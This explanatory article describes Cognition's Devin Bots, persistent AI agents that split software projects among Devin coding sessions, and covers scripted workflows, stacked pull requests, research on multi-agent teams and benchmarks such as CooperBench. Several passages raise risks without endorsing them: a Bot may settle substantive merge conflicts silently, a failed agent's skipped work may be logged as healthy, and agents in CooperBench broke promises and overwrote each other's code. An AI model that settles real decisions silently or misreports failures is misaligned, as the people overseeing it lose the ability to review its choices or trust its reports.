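# Devin Bots: Cognition's persistent agents for managing software projects

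## What Cognition launched, and what a coding agent is

Devin Bots are AI agents that manage software projects. Cognition, a company based in San Francisco, launched them on November 17, 2026. A person gives a Bot a goal, such as making an Android version of an existing iPhone app. The Bot divides the work, assigns the parts to copies of Devin, Cognition's coding agent, and tracks their progress over days or weeks. A Bot counts as a persistent agent because it keeps its identity, memory and goals between tasks and can act without a new prompt. Most public information about Bots comes from Cognition itself, through its documentation, announcements, and interviews with its chief executive, Scott Wu.

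### How a coding agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can write a function that looks right but cannot run it to check. A coding agent adds tools and a loop. The usual tools are a terminal for running commands, an editor for changing files, and a browser for reading documentation and trying out the result. A program called the harness carries out each action the model requests and adds the outcome to the model's next input. The model then picks another action, and the loop continues until the model reports that the job is finished, reaches a limit, or needs a person.

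Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice. A coding agent given the bug report searches the code for every mention of tax. It opens two of the files it finds and runs the existing tests, which all pass, so no test covers the fault. It writes a new test that fails, changes a line in the checkout code and runs everything again. Now the new test passes but an older one, for refunds, fails, so the agent has to find a better fix. Each step depends on the result of the previous one. This loop lets an agent recover from its own mistakes, but if it misunderstands the problem at the start, that error can affect every later step. Early versions of GitHub Copilot, by contrast, suggested code that a programmer could accept or ignore.

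The first version of Devin already had this form. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) described a shell (or terminal), a code editor and a browser inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. Each run of Devin on a piece of work is called a session and has its own cloud machine, an isolated virtual computer on which Devin writes, runs and tests code. Bots direct these cloud sessions. Cognition also offers a command-line version that works on a developer's own files with the developer's credentials. Real Python's *Devin* explains that this version can pass a task to the cloud to finish in the background.

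In *Devin 2.0 and the Future of SWE*, Wu (2025) used how long such a loop can run before it needs help as a practical measure of progress. GPT-3 might produce a few acceptable words before a person had to redirect it, and later models could go longer. Cognition's documentation gives a rough rule of thumb that Devin can most likely do whatever the user could do in three hours, except for "extremely difficult tasks". A project of several weeks is far larger than that, so a person or a program has to divide it into smaller tasks.

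### From repository to merge

A software team keeps its code in a repository, a store of files with a record of every change. Programmers usually work on a branch, a parallel line of the code, rather than editing the main version directly. When a change is ready, they open a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes that others can compare line by line with the existing code. Continuous integration (CI) then builds the software and runs automatic tests on the proposal. Reviewers read the changes, ask questions and request corrections. If the checks pass and the reviewers approve, someone merges the pull request, adding its changes to the main code. Deployment, which releases the new version to users, is often a separate step with its own approval.

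A pull request can fail anywhere along this path. CI may reject it, a reviewer may close it, or it may sit unread. Claims about an agent therefore mean different things depending on whether they cover pull requests that it opened, got ready to merge, or saw merged and deployed. In the release notes for Bots, Cognition treats a pull request that is "ready to merge" as the end point. The decision to merge comes after that, and a team may reserve it for a person or delegate it.

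### Devin before the Bots

Cognition began in 2024 and introduced Devin on March 12 of that year as "the first AI software engineer". The launch video went viral, but only a select group could use Devin at first. Cognition says it made Devin generally available on December 10, 2024.

Over the next two years the company added several of the parts that Bots now use. Devin became able to split a large task among managed Devins, which are sessions that another Devin starts and supervises. Before Bots appeared, Cognition's *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer* already advertised an agent that splits a big task across parallel cloud agents, manages them and reports back. Devin could also schedule its own recurring sessions, which Cognition says keep their state between runs, so each picks up where the last one stopped. Automations, saved rules that start work on a schedule or after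 an event, let teams start Devin from a message in the workplace chat service Slack or a ticket in the task tracker Linear. In July 2026 Cognition bought the Interaction Company, the startup behind an AI assistant called Poke, and used its technology in Bots.

Cognition's business grew very fast in 2026. Its May funding announcement, *More Devins in More Places*, put run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $492 million. In September, Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) put it at almost $900 million and announced over $2 billion of new investment at a valuation of $48 billion, which was the company's valuation when Bots came out. On December 3, Cognition (2026) announced over $3 billion more at a valuation of $78 billion, with a run rate above $1.4 billion. The valuation had tripled in seven months, from $26 billion in May, according to *7개월 만에 몸값 3배 뛴 AI 코딩 괴물*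 (마, 2026), a Korean report on the latest round.

These sums reflect investors' expectations but are little evidence of how well Bots work. They do raise the stakes of a commercial problem that Shao (2026) described in the Fortune article *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet*. OpenAI and Anthropic supply models that Devin runs on, but they also sell their own coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. Better models improve Devin but may also give customers less reason to pay for it. Wu is betting on Bots because he thinks the product around a model matters more as the model improves, since engineers then need more ways to direct it and inspect the results.

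### The launch of November 17

In its release notes, Cognition defines Devin Bots as "always-on Devins with their own identity, memory and permissions." A user gives a Bot a goal, and the Bot breaks the work down, runs Devin sessions in parallel and keeps each one going until its pull request is ready to merge. People can reach a Bot through the web app, Slack, text message or phone, or add it to a group chat.

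Cognition built Devin Bots to take over the work of coordinating agents, according to its press release, which ASCII.jp published in Japanese as *Cognition、AIエージェントのチームを率いてソフトウェア開発を進める「Devin Bots」を発表*. In many teams, engineers who use agents still instruct each one, check its progress and combine the results, and this becomes the new bottleneck as the number of agents grows. A Bot does this work for them and gathers in one place the matters that need a person, such as approving a deployment, supplying an access key or settling a point of the specification.

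Bots were available from the day of the announcement. A customer can describe an outcome and build a Bot around it, or start from a template. Cognition named six main ones:

- **Software Factory** looks for bugs, possible improvements and code that needs tidying in one area of a product. It turns each into a small pull request with evidence that the change works, and adjusts according to which ones people merge or close.
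- **Product Engineer** takes tickets and requests, builds features or fixes bugs, and sees the pull requests through review.
- **QA Engineer** tests every pull request in a real browser and attaches a recording to its report. (QA is quality assurance.)
- **Android Engineer** writes Android features and delivers builds that a company's internal testers can install.
- **Latency Optimizer** identifies slow parts of a system. Once a week it tries to speed up the slowest and opens a pull request with timings from before and after.
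- **Chief of Staff** watches chat channels, passes on news, assigns work to other members of the team and follows it up.

The last of these is a coordinator's job, and its description doesn't mention programming. Cognition has since moved further from programming with DevinDash, a template that orders food through the delivery service DoorDash. The templates can also work together. In the company's example, a QA Bot finds a bug, asks a Developer Bot to fix it and tests the result, while a project-management Bot coordinates over Slack.

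Dozens of customers had early access. Shao names Decagon, Fireworks AI and Reducto. Citigroup is the best-known corporate user in the launch coverage, but the coverage describes it as a customer for the existing Devin, so its experience is not evidence about Bots in particular.

A week later, on November 24, Cognition's Japanese subsidiary presented Devin Bots at a briefing on its business strategy. DeveloperZine's *Cognition、目標を受けて複数のDevinを指揮する「Devin Bots」を国内発表* reports the subsidiary's announcement that sales of enterprise licences in Japan had grown about ninefold in a year. That figure, like Citigroup's experience, concerns Devin as a whole. The subsidiary also said it expected to have more than 50 corporate customers by the end of 2026. On the same day, Cognition held its annual event, Merge Tokyo, where speakers from Mizuho Securities, the internet company DeNA and other Japanese firms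 described how they use Devin and what is left for people to do. DeveloperZine's *「チームの限界を決めるのは、技術ではなく目標の大きさ」Cognition社内とみずほ証券、DeNAら日本企業のDevin活用* covers those talks.

By December 3 Cognition was calling Bots its fastest-growing product yet, without giving a number of users or of Bots.

### A session ends with a task, a Bot holds a goal

In the press release, the head of the Japanese subsidiary described the change as a move from instructing agents task by task to entrusting them with a goal. In the Android example, building the settings screen is a task. A session can write the screen, test it and bring a pull request to the point of merging, and then its work is over. Keeping the Android app matched to the iPhone app is an ongoing goal, because every change to the iPhone app creates new work. The Bot detects each change, decides what it requires and starts the sessions, which still do the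 coding.

Cognition's other examples of Bots in use are also open-ended. One Bot turns each bug report into a fix. Another keeps P99 latency, the response time that 99 percent of requests stay within, under 150 milliseconds. Both jobs are ongoing, because a new bug or a slowdown can appear at any time. Cognition doesn't name the customers or show how long the Bots have met these goals, so the examples are more useful for understanding the intended use than as evidence of success.

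As Cognition describes it, an "always-on" Bot starts work when a schedule or an event triggers it, rather than running continuously. The Bot sets up these schedules and triggers itself. For example, it might check the health of CI every night, respond when a customer reports a problem in a support channel, or look for blocked tasks in the team's current plan. It keeps its memory and instructions between tasks.

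Bots differ less from ordinary Devin than the launch suggests. Ordinary Devin could already divide a large task, start on a schedule and carry state from one run to the next. A Bot combines those functions in a single lasting agent with its own permissions and place in the team's chat. Several colleagues can address it, and an organisation can assign it a budget. Somebody who had set up enough automations could probably have approximated parts of this in September, but they would have had to connect more of the pieces themselves.

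### "Self-driving software"

Wu told Shao that "self-driving software is, I think, the direction that it's going," but added that "it's always up to the human where we're driving to."

The phrase is older than the Bots, and its meaning has shifted. In September, Cognition wrote of the dawn of a "self-driving software era" in which agents would act unprompted, software would improve itself, and computing budgets would go automatically to the uses with the highest impact. Engineers would set goals and priorities. On October 15, *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the term more narrowly, for software that finds and repairs its own faults with Devin attached. It presented a product that investigates alerts and bug reports from live systems and helps to repair them, and described this as a step towards making customers' software self-driving. Wu's remark in November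 fits the broader meaning, since he was talking about Bots that build new products as well as repair old ones.

Parts of the comparison work well. An engineer names an outcome and leaves the Bot to divide up the work, assign it and follow up, much as a passenger names a destination and leaves the steering to the car. Both machines have to keep taking readings and correcting course, and both should hand back control when they cannot proceed safely. The latency example fits best because anyone can read the number and the Bot's job is to bring it back when it drifts, although that is more like cruise control than driving to a destination.

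Unlike a passenger, who usually knows the address, people who commission software often discover what they want by looking at half-finished versions of it. Wu describes engineers at Cognition discussing requirements over whiteboards and scratch paper and trying out what they have built. If the iPhone version of the app relies on a feature that Android phones lack, someone has to decide what counts as a matching Android version, and whoever decides is choosing a small part of the destination. An agent that works for weeks will meet many such questions, most of them too small to bring to a person. Wu's proviso holds for the overall goal, but whether it holds for these smaller decisions depends on which ones the Bot refers back and which it settles alone.

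A Bot's sessions also change the code that later sessions must work on, whereas a car does not change the road. If someone merges a clumsy design in the first week, the Bot has to work with it in the third. A wrong turn is usually visible within minutes, but faulty code can pass every test and fail a month later, when other work already depends on it.

Cognition's September prediction about budgets is harder to reconcile with the proviso than anything Wu said in November. Deciding which use of computing power has the highest impact means ranking goals. People still choose the goals if they decide beforehand how to measure impact, but if they leave that to the agents too, the agents choose some of the goals.

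## How a Bot splits a project among Devin agents

A Bot manages the work and starts Devin sessions to write the code. Cognition's release notes cover this procedure in one sentence, but the company has documented the underlying tools much more fully because any Devin session can use them. One customer, the Japanese workflow software company kickflow, has described a Bot using these tools. In *Devin Bot に毎朝のパフォーマンス改善を任せてみた*, its engineer 芳賀 (2026) describes asking a Bot to look for slow code every morning and fix it.

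Devin agents could delegate work to one another before Bots existed. Cognition's *What is MultiDevin?* describes a 2024 feature in which one manager directed up to ten workers. A person supplied a file of tasks for a single repository, and each worker received one task and a shared prompt. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) introduced managed Devins on March 19, 2026. Since then, Devin has been able to list the tasks itself and write a separate brief for each. The session that does this is called the coordinator, and the sessions it starts are its child sessions. At kickflow, the Bot was the coordinator.

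### From a goal to a pull request ready to merge

**Setting the goal.** The kickflow engineer told the Bot in one sentence to patrol the code regularly, find places to improve performance, and take each one as far as a pull request. The Bot chose a repository and decided to use the code and production data from the monitoring services Datadog and Sentry as evidence. It asked the engineer to correct any wrong choice. It also proposed a daily patrol, which the engineer set for six in the morning. Devin could access several repositories, so the engineer then restricted the Bot to one. The engineer also asked it to assign reviewers to the more complicated pull requests. All this took about 45 minutes, and the first pull request arrived after about 25.

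The Bot has to split the goal into tasks that separate agents can finish. On its first round at kickflow, it found four improvements that it rated as likely to work and started on them without asking. It sent two more to its Inbox, where a Bot puts questions for people, because one resembled a pull request that the team had closed earlier and the other might have changed how search behaves. The Bot included a recommendation with each, and the engineer accepted both. Performance fixes are easy to split up because an agent can often fix one slow database query without touching the next. The parts of a new app depend on each other much more.

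**Writing the briefs.** A managed Devin starts with a clean context, so it must find out or guess whatever the coordinator leaves out of its brief. Cognition's reason for the clean context is that an agent handling too many things in one session accumulates material, loses focus and does each part worse. According to Cognition's documentation, the coordinator can give each managed Devin a specific prompt, a playbook (a saved set of instructions), tags and a limit on ACUs, the units in which Cognition meters use. In one of the company's sample requests, for checking a new light colour scheme, each managed Devin is assigned one page of the application, opens it, tests its components, takes screenshots and reports back. In another, for moving to a new icon library, the coordinator first writes a reusable instruction, and every managed Devin has to run tests before reporting.

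The child sessions run at the same time, each on its own machine. By default, the coordinator starts them without asking, but a user can change a setting to review each batch first. One of Cognition's sample requests limits a security audit to ten sessions at a time. kickflow instead limits the number of pull requests awaiting review. Its Bot keeps turning likely improvements into pull requests, using one child session for each, until ten are waiting. This limit is probably more useful for a small team, because agents can propose changes faster than an engineer can read them.

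The coordinator can schedule messages reminding itself to check on a long-running child session. It can see how much compute each child has used and read the child's full record, including its commands and their results. If a child has misunderstood its brief, the coordinator can send a correction mid-task, and if the child is stuck, it can put the session to sleep or end it. People can also open a child session and write to it directly. If the coordinator doesn't reread the record after that, it may keep working from the old brief.

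Cognition says coordinators also learn from these records how to divide the next task, so each managed Devin makes the next one more effective. The March announcement gives no measurements to support this.

**Resolving conflicts and combining results.** Running sessions on separate machines stops them from overwriting each other's files, but their changes still have to be merged into the main code. If two sessions have edited the same lines, Git, the version control system, reports a conflict and someone has to choose between the versions. Git doesn't detect contradictory changes in different files, so only a test or a careful reader will find them. Cognition says the coordinator resolves conflicts but doesn't explain how it chooses between two versions. The combined result may be a set of pull requests, a single audit report or a summary of which pages passed.

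A new pull request often needs more work after it opens, for instance when another merge changes the underlying code. The kickflow Bot therefore starts each morning by checking open pull requests and unfinished child sessions, and notes what it has learned before looking for new improvements. It also looks through closed pull requests so that it doesn't propose a rejected idea again. When a child session produces a pull request, the Bot checks it and asks the engineer for a review. 芳賀 gives measurements for five of these pull requests, but none had been merged at the time of writing, so the account is better evidence of how a Bot prepares work than of how much of it a team accepts.

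### When a script coordinates better than a model

In the procedure above, a language model decides each next step. This suits unpredictable work but is awkward for 50 nearly identical jobs, because the coordinator has to send the same instructions 50 times and track which jobs have finished. Cognition's *Devin Dynamic Workflows* offers an alternative in which Devin writes a Python script that starts the agents, sets their order and passes results between them. The agents still use judgement on their own pieces.

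Cognition's sample script looks for faulty error handling in three parts of a program: sign-in, billing and search. For each part, the script starts an agent that returns a list of problems in a fixed format. If the list is empty, that part is done. Otherwise the script inserts the list into a prompt for another agent, which fixes the problems, saves its work on a new branch and reports the branch's name. No part waits for the others, so one agent can be fixing billing while another is still examining search. A script can also wait for all the results when a step needs them, such as merging lists of findings and removing duplicates.

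The agents normally run on separate machines and can't see each other's files, so they hand over code as branches. A script can instead run agents on the coordinating session's own machine, where they share one set of files, including unsaved work. Cognition warns that agents writing at the same time must then have strictly separate files or directories.

The main technical advantage of a script is that an interrupted run can resume. The system records each agent's result under a key computed from the agent's prompt, output format and settings. If a run stops after 30 of 50 files, Devin restarts the script from the top, and the script reuses the 30 recorded results and starts new agents only for the remaining 20 files. If someone edits one prompt, that agent runs again, along with everything that depends on its result.

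For this to work, the script has to make the same calls every time. It can't put today's date or a random number into a prompt, because the key would change and the agent would run again. Any step that needs outside information has to happen inside an agent's call, so that the script can reuse the recorded answer. But the key doesn't appear to include the state of the code, so a run that resumes after four days may reuse an audit of code that has since changed.

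Cognition recommends a script when a project has about five or more independent pieces with results to combine, or when the work happens in stages, such as finding problems, fixing them and verifying the fixes. It advises against a script when one or two sessions are enough, when the pieces are tightly connected, or when an ordinary program could make the change mechanically, because the program would be faster and more reliable than agents. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar feature, with scripts in JavaScript. Anthropic recommends it for tasks that need more agents than one conversation can coordinate, or when people want a script they can read and run again.

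As a rough test, a script can coordinate the work if someone could write down the order of the steps before seeing any results. Cognition gives the example of a test suite that fails intermittently. The script runs the suite, has agents fix the failures and repeats until the tests pass three times in a row or a round fixes nothing new. Although the fixes are unpredictable, the loop and its stopping rule are fixed in advance, and a person can read the rule before the work starts. A model coordinates better when a result may change the plan. If an agent discovers halfway through that two features share a hidden component, the coordinator should divide the remaining work differently. A script will keep the old division unless its author foresaw the problem.

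Scripts also need a rule for failed agents. The script can retry, skip the piece, substitute a default answer or stop the run. Skipping is risky if nobody notices it. In Cognition's sample, a skipped piece could go unnoticed because the progress log prints the same message, "no fix needed/failed", for a healthy part of the program and for one whose agent failed.

A workflow can run for at most seven days, so it could handle one stage of a weeks-long project, but not all of it. The user approves the script before it runs, unless they have turned on automatic approval. According to Cognition's *Dynamic Workflows*, a later version of the documentation, enterprise accounts can't use workflows until an administrator turns them on. Otherwise, any Devin session can run one. That should include sessions that a Bot starts, but 芳賀 doesn't describe the kickflow Bot using a workflow.

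### Stacked pull requests for large changes

Some work has to happen in order. For example, a feature might need a new database column, then server code that reads the column, then a screen that displays it. A single pull request with all three would be long and hard to review. But if Devin opened three unrelated pull requests, the code for the screen wouldn't work until the other two had merged.

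A stack is an ordered series of pull requests, called layers. The bottom layer branches from the main code, and each of the others builds on the branch of the one below. Reviewers see only the change that each layer adds. Devin uses GitHub's own version of stacks, which entered public preview on July 30, 2026 (GitHub, *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview*, 2026). According to GitHub's *About stacked PRs*, if one piece of code depends on another, the other must be in the same layer or a lower one. Shared data types and database changes therefore go near the bottom, and screens go near the top.

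According to Cognition's *Introducing PR Stacks*, Devin receives explicit information about how the parts of the code depend on each other. It combines this with what the organisation has taught it, such as how the team releases database changes. It can also split an existing pull request of, say, 4,000 lines into layers.

According to Cognition's *Stacked PRs*, Devin then announces the stack by name, opens the pull requests and watches CI on every layer. If a reviewer asks for a change near the bottom, the layers above may conflict with it. Devin resolves these conflicts silently and asks a person only when one involves "a substantive decision". Merging any layer also merges every open layer below it in a single operation, so the screen can't be merged before the database column it needs.

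Stacks can contain 2 to 100 pull requests and work only on GitHub.com, so teams that keep their code on GitLab, Bitbucket or their own GitHub server can't use them. Devin stays attached to the pull requests "for the life of the session", which suggests that one session normally builds the whole stack. If so, a coordinator would give a chain of dependent changes to one child and spread independent changes across several.

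### Bots that pass work to each other

A child session works for the coordinator that started it, but a Bot has its own goal, so two Bots work together more like colleagues with different jobs. Many of these jobs come from the templates, and besides the six main ones Cognition mentions a code reviewer and an on-call engineer. Someone who shares Bots with a group can also allow the Bots in that group to message each other, through a setting Cognition has added since the launch.

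In Cognition's launch example, a QA Bot passes a bug to a Developer Bot. The advantage of using separate Bots is that the tester didn't write the code and can start from what the user should see. But if the QA Bot reported only that "Booking is broken", the Developer Bot would have to find the bug again. A useful message would give the version tested, the steps that trigger the bug, and the expected and actual results, preferably with a recording. Cognition hasn't published the messages from its example, so it is hard to judge how well its Bots report bugs to each other.

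A bug can also go unhandled when two Bots share the work. A coordinator has a list of its child sessions and can check each one, but with two Bots, the QA Bot may be waiting for a fix while the Developer Bot has already filed the report as intended behaviour. The project-management Bot in Cognition's example is presumably there to catch such cases. A ticket in the team's tracker would also help, because both Bots and any person could see who has the bug and whether it is still open.

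### The Android version of an iPhone app

The Android example comes from Shao, who doesn't describe the pieces into which a Bot would divide the work. Suppose that the iPhone app books fitness classes and has screens for signing in, viewing the timetable, booking and settings, and that customers pay with Apple Pay, which Android phones don't have. One possible division looks like this, with arrows leading from each piece to those that depend on it:

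```
1 List every screen and rule in the iPhone app
  ├─> 2 Person decides what replaces Apple Pay ──────────┐
  └─> 3 Empty Android project that builds and passes CI  │
        └─> 4 Data types and server calls                │
              ├─> 5 Sign-in screen                       │
              ├─> 6 Timetable screen                     │
              ├─> 7 Settings screen                      │
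              └─> 8 Booking screen <─────────────────────┘

5, 6, 7, 8 ──> 9 Test of the whole app ──> 10 Build for internal testers
10 ──> 11 Watch the iPhone app, and return to 1 for each change
```

Cognition's *Devin Docs* include guides to running Android apps on an emulator (a simulated phone) inside a session, and iPhone apps in Apple's simulator on a Mac in the cloud. So Devin can try out both the original and the copy. The numbered plan is an illustration.

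| Pieces | Documented or reported | Illustrative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Devin can run and test iPhone apps | The Bot starts by making a list |
| 2 | A Bot contacts people when it needs a decision | The Apple Pay question |
| 3 to 8 | A Bot divides work and runs sessions in parallel | These pieces and their order |
| 9 | Devin can run and test Android apps | A separate test of the whole app |
| 10 | The Android Engineer template delivers builds to internal testers | The point at which it does so |
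| 11 | A Bot keeps the Android app up to date, and events on GitHub can start Devin | A check after every merge |

Little can run in parallel until piece 4 exists, because each session building a screen would have to invent its own way of representing a class or a customer. After that, sessions can build three screens at once. The booking screen also needs the decision on payment, so the Bot should ask for it early, while other sessions are busy. A poor coordinator would notice that the decision was needed only when it reached the booking screen, or would choose a payment service without asking.

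A good brief for the settings screen might point the session to the iPhone version and tell it to match that version's behaviour but follow Android's layout conventions, and to use the shared data types without editing them. If the session needs a different data type, it should stop and tell the Bot. The session should also run the screen on the emulator, attach a recording and open a pull request. The instruction about shared types matters most for the project because three other sessions rely on the same code.

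Later the iPhone team adds a waiting list for full classes. The merge triggers the Bot, which first has to decide whether the change affects Android (a new widget for the iPhone's home screen might not). The waiting list needs a new data type, new server calls and changes to the booking screen, in that order, so it suits a single session that builds a stack of three pull requests. A spelling correction would need only one pull request. Sometimes a trigger will fail or the Bot will wrongly dismiss a change, and the two apps will end up different without any error message. The Bot could limit this by running both apps every week and comparing them.

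### Where the process can break

Dividing the app by screen is natural, but it can separate work that depends on the same rule. Suppose customers can cancel until two hours before a class. The timetable uses this rule to show a cancel button, and the booking screen uses it to calculate a refund. If the coordinator missed the rule in piece 1, two sessions may each write their own version, with the timetable counting from the start of the class and the booking screen from the time the doors open. Both pull requests pass their tests, but a customer who cancels between the two deadlines gets no refund. Following Cognition's advice to keep tightly connected work in one session would prevent this, but the coordinator has to recognise the connection before it divides the work.

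**Clashing edits.** In a 2026 essay published by Cognition, a writer who had argued against building multi-agent systems ten months earlier said that a narrower class of them worked. In these systems, several agents contribute intelligence while "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that changes happen one at a time. Bots seem to follow this principle only loosely. Each branch may have only one writer, but a Bot can have many branches open at once and has to reconcile them later. That works well if the pieces rarely touch the same code. When they do, the Bot or one of its sessions has to judge whether a conflict is trivial or involves a real choice, and it may settle a real choice without telling anyone.

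**A shared assumption that nobody checks.** The kickflow repository automatically merges pull requests that meet certain conditions. The Bot assumed that this applied to its own pull requests and turned one back into a draft, but the system excludes pull requests that Devin creates. The mistake did no harm, and 芳賀 advises telling a Bot about such local arrangements at the start. Such a mistake is more serious when the Bot copies it into every brief. Suppose piece 1 records that class times are in the phone's time zone, when the iPhone app always shows them in the gym's. All the sessions then make the same error, so their work still fits together. If the Bot writes the brief for the whole-app test from the same list, the tester will confirm the wrong times as correct. The tester could catch the error by opening the iPhone app on a phone set to another time zone and comparing the two timetables.

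## When a team of agents does better than one

Cognition once advised against agent teams altogether because of a problem that can be as small as a timetable and a booking screen counting the same deadline from different times. Walden Yan, a co-founder and the chief product officer, made the argument in a June 2025 essay, "Don't Build Multi-Agents". *The Case Against Multi-Agents* (Kellogg, 2025) quoted the essay's opening complaint that frameworks for building agents had been "surprisingly disappointing".

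Yan's example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between pipes. A main agent asks one subagent for the background and another for the bird. The first makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that doesn't move like the one in Flappy Bird. A final agent then has to combine two pieces that don't belong together. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan, compares the process to a game of telephone, in which critical information gets lost.

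Sending the original request to every subagent would solve only part of this. Two subagents that both know the game is Flappy Bird can still choose different drawing styles if neither sees the other's work. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the essay, Yan wanted agents to share full records of their work instead of single messages. Yan argued that every action contains unstated decisions, and that agents that can't see each other's decisions will make conflicting ones.

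Yan had seen this happen between two models. In some early coding tools, a large model described an edit in words and a small model carried it out, and even a slight ambiguity in the description could lead to a wrong edit. By 2025 a single model more often did both. Yan also recommended using a single agent for whole projects, one that works through the pieces in order and can see everything it did before. When the history becomes too long, another model condenses it. Kellogg objected that the condensing model is already a second agent.

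That same month Anthropic reported that a team of its models had beaten a single agent by 90.2 percent on an internal test of research tasks. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as an ordinary chat. Kellogg thought the two companies' positions only appeared to conflict. Research is mostly reading, and agents that only read can't undo each other's choices.

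### Why Cognition changed its advice

Nine months after the essay, Cognition released managed Devins, arguing that an agent with too much in its context does each part of a job worse. A month later Yan published a follow-up, which Cognition announced as "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working". ZenML (2026) describes the three arrangements it covers: one agent writes code and another reviews it, a small model calls a larger one for help with difficult decisions, or a manager divides a large task among child agents. The managers were for jobs that could take a week and several pull requests. Yan still considered communication between agents hard.

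Buteau, who has collected Yan's public remarks, adds that a model's decisions get worse over a long run and that a reviewer does better with a clean context. This reverses part of the argument in the 2025 essay, where the danger was that agents knew too little about each other's work. An agent can also have so much history in its context that it reasons badly. A good coordinator balances these risks by judging what each agent needs to know.

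The design of Bots only partly addresses Yan's original objection. A coordinator can read a child session's full record, which is the kind of sharing Yan called for in the essay, but the child receives only a brief and makes most of the unstated decisions. The coordinator finds out about a bad decision afterwards, if it reads the right part of the record. Cognition's examples of managed Devins avoid this problem because pages, packages and batches of components are easy to divide into separate tasks.

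Building the shared data types first, as in the Android plan, reduces the risk, and a session that builds a whole stack of pull requests follows Yan's single-agent design. The remaining risk comes from decisions that nobody thought to write down, and Cognition has published no figures on how often they cause trouble.

### The limit on speed

Even if every piece fits, a team can only speed up the part of the work that it can divide. Call that share p and the number of agents N. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

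**1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)**

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and have long used it to work out the gain from adding processors to a computer. If a job takes one agent 100 hours and 70 of those hours can be divided, ten agents finish that part in 7 hours. The other 30 hours don't change, so the whole job takes 37 hours, which is 2.7 times faster. A thousand agents would still need just over 30 hours, and no team could do the job more than about 3.3 times faster.

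This leaves out coordination. Suppose the coordinator spends an hour on each agent, writing its brief, reading its record and merging its work. A team of ten now takes 47 hours and a team of thirty takes 62, so the larger team is slower.

The formula also assumes that the pieces are equal in size. If the four screens of the Android app take 15 hours each and everything else takes 40, four sessions can finish in 55 hours. But if the booking screen alone takes 30 of the 60 hours, the project needs 70 hours, even if the other screens are finished sooner. When one engineer reads every pull request, human review is also part of the undivided work. Kickflow's limit on waiting pull requests reflects this.

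*The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book on managing programmers, argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for a similar effect in teams of agents that build web applications. The number of tokens per agent fell as the teams grew to about eight agents, as one would expect when more agents share the same job. The total kept rising, so smaller teams still used fewer tokens overall. Past about eight agents, tokens per agent rose, which means each additional agent used more than the average of those already there.

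### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

A team could also succeed at tasks that a single agent fails, because its members can explore different possibilities and check each other's work. To test this fairly, researchers have to give the team and the single agent the same amount of computation, since otherwise the team may do better only because it used more.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, they discussed the task as equals. In the third, they worked under a coordinator, and in the fourth they had a coordinator but could also talk to each other. Prompts, tools and the total budget stayed the same across 260 combinations of model, design and type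 of task. Because team members shared that budget, each had fewer rounds of work than a single agent.

| Type of task | Teams' success relative to a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 57% to 81% higher |
| Research on the web | From 35% lower to 9% higher |
| Office tasks | From 11% lower to 6% higher |
| Command-line tasks | 2% higher for separate agents, 19% lower with a coordinator |
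| Fixing reported issues on GitHub | 2% to 15% lower |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 39% to 70% lower |

In finance, a coordinated team raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631. Its members could research several aspects of a question at once, while a single agent had to research them one at a time and covered each in less depth. The Minecraft tasks were narrower. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks in place and crafted the object. A coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although neither job needed its own agent, and used up its budget on messages.

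The GitHub issues are the closest to Devin's work, and every kind of team did slightly worse on them than a single agent. Kim and colleagues relate this to a general pattern in which extra agents do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. There is less left to gain, and coordination still takes extra work. The strongest models in the study were from the same generation as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents have improved a great deal since, so teams may now be even less useful for tasks of this size. But each issue is about one session's work, so it would make little sense for a Bot to split it. Each model also attempted only 20 issues with each design, so a difference as small as 2 percent could be chance.

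The study gives some support for using a coordinator. By one measure, separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, but coordinated agents amplified them only 4.4 times because the coordinator could catch mistakes before combining the results. These figures estimate the extra computing caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

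Designs should be compared on equal budgets, but customers don't have to choose between them that way. A company that wants its Android app a month earlier may be happy to pay for ten agents that together use far more computing than one.

### When agents share code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can work together on the same program. It has 652 tasks built around 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code, and each has to add a different feature. The features are compatible, but in 77 percent of the tasks the reference solutions conflict. Each agent sees only its own assignment, works on its own machine and can message the other at any time. A script then merges the results and runs the tests for both features.

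Pairs that used GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both features. Messages reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate, which fits Yan's point that code can merge cleanly and still contain contradictory decisions. Agents sent messages that were vague or too late, left direct questions unanswered and broke promises. Some overwrote code that they expected to merge without trouble. Occasionally a pair divided the work well or negotiated a solution.

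Two aspects of the test limit how far its results apply to Bots. The features are small, with the original changes all under 200 lines, so a single agent could easily keep both in context. It would lose that advantage on a project too large for one context. CooperBench also has no coordinator, whereas a Bot knows about both features and can write compatible briefs for its child sessions. The results therefore apply better to two Bots changing the same code as equals than to one Bot's child sessions.

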